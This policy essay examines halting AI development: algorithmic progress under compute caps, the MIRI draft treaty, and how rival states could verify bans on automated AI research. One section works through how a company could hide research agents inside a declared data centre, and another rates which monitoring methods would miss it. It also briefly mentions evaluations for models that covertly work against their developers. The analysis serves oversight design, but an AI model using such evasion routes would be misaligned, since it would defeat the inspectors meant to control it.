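All these figures assume that methods would keep improving at the same rate if training runs stopped growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested where the 22,000-fold gain had come from by replacing one improvement at a time in a small modern model with its older equivalent, then measuring how much more computing power the model needed to reach the same score. Most improvements cut the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements, including the switch to the transformer (the basic design of today's language models), cut it by a factor of 7.9. Even with allowances for untested improvements, the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

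The team then trained transformers and an older design, the LSTM, at a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computing power than the LSTM to reach a modest score, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the amounts of computing power used in 2023, the team estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers improved efficiency by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text improved it by a factor of 3.7. These two changes account for 88% of the gains the team could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

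If future gains follow this pattern, a halt would slow algorithmic progress as well as training. Developers could not use improvements that help only in larger runs, and might never find them, because these can look unimpressive or even harmful in small tests. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

But their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, so the factor of 352 is a long extrapolation, and they warn that it is sensitive to small errors in the measured trend. *Algorithmic progress in language models* looked for the same effect in data on past models and found it negligible. Progress has also been rapid at a fixed level of performance that is now modest. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor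 of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

The measured rate also depends on the baseline algorithm. In one example from Gundlach and colleagues, the same series of ever larger models improves by 63% a year measured against LSTMs but not at all measured against ordinary transformers. This is because the newest design in the series is twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at every size, while its advantage over LSTMs grows with size. A forecast of algorithmic progress during a halt should therefore use current methods as its baseline, unlike most published rates.

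### What discoveries cost

An improvement that helps mainly at large scale may still take little compute to discover. All the models in "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, together took about 4 × 10^19 computing operations on one machine with eight chips. That is 1/25,000 of 10^24 operations, a limit that some campaigners now propose for a single training run.

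*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated the computing power used in the original papers behind 36 pretraining innovations, including the transformer, traced back from two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A quarter needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and could be checked without training a whole model. About half would have been possible under a limit equal to GPT-2's training compute, or with no more than eight Nvidia H100 chips.

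These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so they understate the computing power the discoveries required. But researchers with less computing power would also have used it more carefully. The study counts innovations without weighing their importance, and it excludes the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It found that the operations used per innovation were growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take 10^24 operations, and a strict limit on computing power would slow research much more than it would have in the past.

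### How much slower?

Effective compute can be estimated roughly by multiplying growth in training compute by algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train notable models has been growing about 4.1-fold a year. If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, effective compute grows about 12.3-fold. A halt removes the growth in training compute. The last column compares growth on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.

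| Case | Yearly gain in effective compute | Share of the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Before the halt, without AI's help | 12.3× | 100% |
| Halt, algorithmic progress unchanged | 3× | 44% |
| Halt, AI doubles algorithmic growth | 9× | 88% |
| Halt, lack of larger runs halves algorithmic growth | 1.7× | 22% |
| Halt, both effects | 3× | 44% |

On these assumptions, a halt would slow growth by between an eighth and nearly four-fifths. A bit over half seems a reasonable guess, though nobody has measured how strong either effect would be. During a complete halt, the remaining growth would steadily improve the model that someone could train once the halt ended, but would hardly improve the best model already trained.

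A cap on training compute works differently, because developers may train any model below it and can use better methods as soon as they find them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, concludes that a cap would not pause AI development even if it were set below what developers commonly use. It would probably delay development by a few years. The frontier training runs of 2025 used 10 to 100 times as much compute as a cap of 10^24 operations would allow. If algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, models trained under that cap would match the 2025 frontier in about two to four years. If it improved ninefold a year, they would take one to two years.

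### Four designs

A halt could restrict the training runs, the experiments, the agents or the research itself. The last column of the table below shows what each design would do in the 81-fold example.

| Design | What it leaves open | A fixed budget after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training runs | Agents, experiments and better methods | Up to 81× |
| Cap that also covers experiments | Cheap discoveries, theory and faster code | About 9×, if losing half the innovations halves the growth rate |
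| Ban on AI agents in AI research | Research by people, with all their chips | About 9× |
| Limits on research itself | Secret work, and permitted research that turns out to be useful | Close to 1×, if everyone obeys |

Regulators would have to keep lowering a cap on the computing power used in training runs as algorithms improved. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes that an expert panel do this with the help of broad capability tests. The panel would lower the cap when a model reached a given score with less computing power than before. But the more efficient model would already exist by then, and its developers could have shared the method.

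A cap that covers experiments could limit each organisation to, say, 10^21 operations a month, or to a handful of chips. It would also restrict agents, since they need chips too. Applying it to a whole company would shut down most of the company's services, so regulators would presumably exempt work for customers. They would then have to make sure that no exempt agents were doing AI research.

A ban on using AI agents in AI research would address the acceleration most directly, but it would only slow research to human speed. It would also stop the agents that have done well in safety research, unless it made an exception. Someone could break the ban with a small number of chips and models that anyone can download.

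Of the four measures, only limits on research could bring algorithmic progress close to zero. Barnett thinks governments would need some such limits to restrain AI for more than a few months. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), few governments try to monitor or steer research on algorithms, largely because it is so difficult politically and in practice.

### The MIRI draft agreement

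*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full treaty that combines limits on training with limits on research. Four researchers at MIRI, including Barnett, wrote it and published it that November. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states through an executive council, and a technical body would run the agreement day to day.

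The agreement sets four limits on computing power:

- **Above 10^24 operations**, training is forbidden. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24**, a developer must hand over its code and data for inspection. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run, which may use only methods on an approved list.
- **Above 10^23**, nobody may do further training on a model that existed before the agreement.
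- **Above the equivalent of 16 H100 chips**, worth about $500,000 in 2025, a group of chips has to be in a monitored facility.

The limit on chips makes the limit on training harder to break. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so a small hidden group could do minor work but would struggle to train anything forbidden. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten the limits immediately, but keeping the change beyond 30 days would need the council's approval.

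The research rules cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, better ways to make AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. The technical body would classify each project as either banned or controlled, which means that officials monitor it. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal if it didn't make AI more capable in general. Each state would have to punish violations.

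Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea but give three reasons to do so here. First, steady threefold progress each year would eventually make ordinary computers dangerous. Second, a single discovery can bring a sudden jump; by one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' worth of progress. Third, someone might find a different approach to AI that needs far fewer chips, and limits on chips would then achieve little.

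If one state suspects another of a violation, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The council can then demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members may sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities involved. They must state publicly what they are targeting and what would make them stop, and other members promise not to retaliate. The council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a ruling against itself. The other would then have to drop the complaint or use force on its own judgement, which is close to the standoff that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe.

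The draft would allow people to keep running existing models. That was a reasonable choice in August 2025, when Scher and colleagues thought those models were not obviously capable enough to advance AI research much by themselves. It is harder to defend after METR's finding that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. The research ban would apply to a company's AI agents as well as its staff, but the draft would enforce it partly by interviewing researchers and tracking where they work. Barnett accepts that rules aimed at human researchers would be far less effective once AI could do their jobs.

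A serious problem with using automated research as the trigger is that the halt would start only once a model that can automate AI research exists. The halt would then have to control how people use that model, and other states might never believe that a developer had deleted every copy. The draft is meant to take effect before anyone trains such a model, when a limit on training would be nearly enough.

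### The case against restricting research

It would be very hard to define which work a rule restricting algorithmic research should cover. For example, a hospital's researchers might find a way to train a diagnostic model on a tenth of the usual data, and publishing the method could become a crime if it also worked for language models.

Such a rule also threatens free speech and privacy, since officials would have to know who was working on what. The United States has treated some nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional. In 1979, the government tried to stop a magazine from printing details of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. AI research would be harder to contain, because millions of people already know the basics. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the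 controls, but think letting a few people build superintelligence would concentrate power far more.

Enforcement would also be uneven. A large project would have trouble hiding its chips and staff, but a few people with a new idea and ordinary computers might go unnoticed. Researchers could move to a country outside the agreement.

These objections are good reasons to keep the banned area small, but weaker reasons to have no limits at all, because a ban can slow progress even if it doesn't stop all the research. Most researchers obey the law, and ending funding and publication would stop much of the open exchange of methods. In 1975, biologists at the Asilomar conference agreed not to do some of the most dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, though they gave up much less than AI companies would.

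### How a halt ends

Scher and colleagues would keep the restrictions for as long as necessary, potentially for decades. Possible conditions for lifting them include a years-long record of solving AI safety problems and a closely monitored global project to develop AI. A state could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large groups of AI chips.

Finke looked at how earlier treaties on weapons and the environment end, and found that none of them sets out specific criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. Most mainly say how a dissatisfied member can leave. The paper compares several ways to decide when to relax a limit on AI:

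- **A fixed date** is easy to verify but says nothing about whether the danger has passed.
- **Progress in safety** follows the danger more closely, but the parties have to agree on how to measure it.
- **A period without AI incidents** is weak evidence about more capable models, and someone who wanted to prolong the halt could cause an incident.
- **Conditions written later** give experts time to work out what is needed, but the parties would be signing up to rules they had not seen.

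Safety tests can look reassuring too early. In one case that Finke describes, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours attacking an AI system's safeguards, and none got harmful output on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. States are more likely to sign such an agreement than an indefinite halt, but a disagreement could end the halt without anyone having shown that training was safe.

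Ending the halt all at once could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities. After five years of threefold annual algorithmic progress, a training run of the old size would be equivalent to one using 243 times as much compute before the halt, and nobody would have studied any models in between. If AI had doubled the exponential growth rate throughout, to ninefold a year, the multiple would be about 59,000. Developers might also have many more chips. Finke warns that companies confident of a fixed end date could prepare for it during the halt, which would make the jump bigger.

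Finke therefore envisages raising the limit gradually, but the first limit would have to be very low. If methods had improved 243-fold, regulators would have to restrict the first new model to 1/81 of the computing power used before the halt to keep its gain in effective compute to threefold. Four more threefold increases in computing power would bring training back to its old size, with time to test a model at each step. After a 59,000-fold improvement, the first run could use only about 1/20,000 of the computing power used before the halt.

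Small tests may also underestimate the improvement. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, a 7.9-fold advantage at a modest level of performance grew to 29-fold at a better one. If the same happened with methods developed during a halt, a step planned as threefold could turn out to be elevenfold. Regulators would need to start even lower and measure each new model's gain before allowing a larger model.

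## Could rival states check that no one has crossed the line?

Raising a limit in small steps only works if someone can see what every developer is doing at each step. IFP thinks the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce limits on automated research within one country, without new technology. That threat probably isn't enough between rival states, because neither government would take the other's word that its companies had stopped.

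### Why a training run is easier to find

A large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks, and the chips have to exchange data constantly, so an inspector who knows where they are has a fair chance of noticing the run. A research agent, however, is a trained model running on a few chips, like the models a company runs to serve its customers. An agent fixing a bug in a bank's payment software puts much the same load on the hardware as one fixing a bug in the code that will train the next model.

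Whether a company has crossed the line also depends on what its staff do. Suppose two companies run the same agents on the same number of chips, using the same amount of electricity. Researchers at the first choose the experiments and reject a third of what the agents propose, while those at the second approve everything unread. The second company has automated far more of its research, but a rival state would have to examine both companies' code, unreleased models and daily work to see the difference.

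Governments see little of this even in their own countries, because companies have no legal duty to disclose most of it. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a US bill, would require developers to report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can materially speed up or automate AI research. Those reports would go to the US government, so they wouldn't inform China's.

Scher and colleagues warn that once such models exist, controlling how people run them would take more invasive measures than those in their draft treaty.

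### What each method would show

The ratings below are for detecting automated research only. Some methods that do badly here would work well for a cap on training.

| Method | What it would show | Could it detect automated research? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and locations | How much computing power exists, and where | Poor: gives only an upper limit on the number of agents |
| Meters in data centres | Whether chips are probably training models or running them | Poor for agents, fair for larger experiments |
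| Limits on links between chips | That chips cannot combine for a large training run | Almost useless |
| Spot checks on computation | Whether a job matches its description | Poor, unless the description covers its purpose |
| AI inspectors | Whether private code and logs reveal a breach | Good in principle, but unproven |
| Evaluators inside companies | How staff and agents actually work | Good, where they have full access |
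| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whether people still make the decisions | Fair, if staff dare to talk |
| Intelligence gathering | Undeclared sites and private plans | Unpredictable |

Inspectors can't visit a data centre they don't know about, so chip counts have to come first. Scher and colleagues propose finding existing chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, power consumption and short-notice inspections. Tracking only new chips would leave the current stock available for hidden projects. But a chip's location doesn't show who is using it, and a search of every data centre in China would miss chips that Chinese companies use abroad. IFP reports a White House claim that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model through cloud services on Nvidia chips in Thailand.

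Meters could record a data centre's power draw and a few other signals, and inspectors would infer from these what kind of work was running. AI agents doing research would look like any other trained model in use. Their experiments might stand out, since many involve training small models, but some of the data centre's customers train small models too.

Al Ramiah and colleagues list fixed clusters as one way to block large training runs. Chips in a fixed cluster can exchange data only with other chips in the same cluster. An agent that needs eight chips would run just as well in a cluster of eight.

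A spot check would automatically re-run a small sample of a data centre's jobs to confirm that they match what the operator declared, without revealing sensitive data. This privacy makes the check acceptable, but it also hides the purpose of the work. For example, the check can confirm that a model answered a certain request, as the operator declared, without revealing that the request was to improve the model's successor.

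An AI inspector would let states check compliance without revealing their private code and logs to each other. A trusted AI system would read this material, report only whether anyone had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. Both states would have to trust the same system and be sure that it had seen everything. IFP considers none of these technologies mature, and says that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification.

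Interviews could help reveal a violation, because staff know whether they still choose the experiments. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough to interview many of them. But automation reduces the number of people a secret project needs. California law already protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers, and a federal bill would strengthen those protections. Someone who told a foreign government about a secret state project would face a much greater risk than those employees do.

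IFP expects that intelligence agencies would have to do much of the checking if states made a deal before the verification technology was ready. It wants American agencies to spy on Chinese AI executives, lead researchers and company computer systems. An intercepted message saying that agents now choose the experiments would be better evidence than any meter reading, but no state can count on getting one. IFP's model for a verification programme is Project Vela, which the US used to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests. Sensors can detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but automated research gives off no comparable signal.

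### A data centre with a hidden tenth

Suppose states have banned automated AI research, and a company declares a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips as a commercial service. The company uses nine-tenths of the site to serve customers and secretly runs research agents on the rest. If the whole site produced 10^12 tokens a day, a tenth of OpenAI's output, the hidden part would produce 10^11. If one researcher's daily work takes 500,000 tokens, the agents could do the work of 200,000 researchers, though they would be very short of chips for experiments.

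The chip count would be correct, the links between chips would be within the rules, and the meters would show trained models in use. If the company had used the same 10,000 chips for a secret training run, the meters and the limits on links would be much more likely to expose it. The meters would have to run continuously, though, because 10,000 H100s would need little more than a day to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations, which would take sixteen H100s about two years.

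Random spot checks would easily pick out some of the research jobs. If a tenth of all jobs are research, a sample of 44 has a 99% chance of containing at least one:

1 − 0.9^44 ≈ 0.99

Recognising hidden research is much harder. Suppose a tenth of the jobs at a data centre are hidden research, and a check flags 5% of those jobs but also wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It would flag 1.4% of all jobs there, compared with 1% at an honest data centre, and nearly two-thirds of the flags at the cheating site would be false alarms. These rates are invented, because nobody has measured real ones. IFP proposes a contest that could help, in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team cheated. Hiding research among a data centre's other jobs, as in this example, would be a good test case.

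An inspector who could see the customer accounts would do better, because they would find that a tenth of the capacity had no paying customer, or one that was a shell company. But Anthropic keeps customer data off limits even to METR's embedded staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. This protects customers' right to privacy, but it would also let a company hide its research from evaluators by labelling it as customer traffic.

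Evaluators might instead notice the results, such as new training methods that no researcher remembers devising. During a halt, though, the company could hold back its discoveries until training resumed. If it were caught, it would probably be because an employee disclosed the research.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Since September, developers have begun admitting outsiders who could, in principle, see how research is done. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for signs that they covertly work against their developers, argues for this access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models. This applies even more to automated research,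 where an inspector has to judge the procedures themselves.

Anthropic announced METR's embedded access in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), saying it wanted to bring evaluators' understanding of its systems closer to its own. CNA reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Model architecture and customer data are off limits. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier of access need approval to publish anything.

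Six evaluators is a small team, given that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once on its main internal platform in August, or 5,000 for each evaluator. The evaluators would have to depend heavily on the company's logs and on AI to search them.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), a post on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo warns that such schemes "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give the evaluators' findings little weight. Apollo has a stake in the issue because it is becoming an embedded evaluator.

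A rival state's more basic objection would be that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. China has little reason to accept an American nonprofit's assurance about an American company, and the US would be just as wary of an auditor picked by a Chinese company.

Embedded evaluators could still help start talks. Before the September dialogue, Chinese state television said the US should investigate its own companies and subject them to third-party audits before asking China to accept rules. The Center for American Progress thinks the US has already mostly met this condition. That seems generous, since one of its examples is an Illinois law that won't require audits until January 2028.

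### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The two sides are meant to share testing methods, warn each other of serious incidents, and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", in the words of Scott Bessent, quoted by The Straits Times.

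Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Chinese state media reported that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

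Even if it were put in writing, it would have the same weakness as the Beijing clause on self-improvement. An officer who approves every recommendation without reading it would still count as involved, and a rival would find it very hard to discover that the officer wasn't reading them.

The dispute over chips worsened on November 16, when the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres. Two Chinese ministries objected. The rule may remove some places where a Chinese company could hide research. But Bessent says China is ordering few of the American chips it is allowed to buy while it tries to build its own. The more China succeeds, the less anyone will be able to learn about its computing power from American sales records.

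Trump said after the meeting that both leaders want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. VOA quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation". The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Neither government seems to have proposed inspecting AI companies or defining automated research. IFP suggests the two governments start by discussing which verification technologies they would use, and whether to inspect each other or bring in a third party. They could do that without agreeing to slow anything down.

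### A cap or inspectors?

Al Ramiah and colleagues defend computing power as an indirect but practical measure of risk, because it is objective and lets governments act before a dangerous capability appears. If states refuse to let inspectors into their companies, a compute cap is nearly the only form of this trigger that rivals can check. With chip counts and meters, rivals could detect many large training runs but would learn almost nothing about whether people or AI systems were doing the research.

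However, a cap is a different rule from a halt triggered by automated research. Agents could do all the research while every developer stayed below the cap, and even perfect verification of the cap wouldn't reveal this.

Only inspectors inside companies could routinely see whether researchers still make the decisions, but they can't watch sites they don't know about, so they would need the chip counts too. They would also need to see customer traffic and research code, some of which Anthropic withholds even from a nonprofit it chose itself. Anthropic would be far more reluctant to show this material to a rival government, whose inspectors might learn how to speed up their own country's research. AI inspectors might eventually solve this problem. Until then, IFP says, a reliable international agreement would probably require intrusive measures such as large-scale inspections or shutting down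 data centres, and a deal to slow AI could in practice become a pause.

Rivals that wanted an agreement now would do best to combine the two approaches. Chip counts and meters would enforce a cap on training runs, while evaluators acceptable to both sides would watch the research at declared sites. The rivals could treat a refusal of access as a breach. This would probably catch a large company that automated its research openly, but it could easily miss the hidden tenth. The cap would limit the damage, because a cheater who found better methods would risk detection by using them in a large training run. That protection would last only until the methods were good enough to make a run below the cap dangerous.
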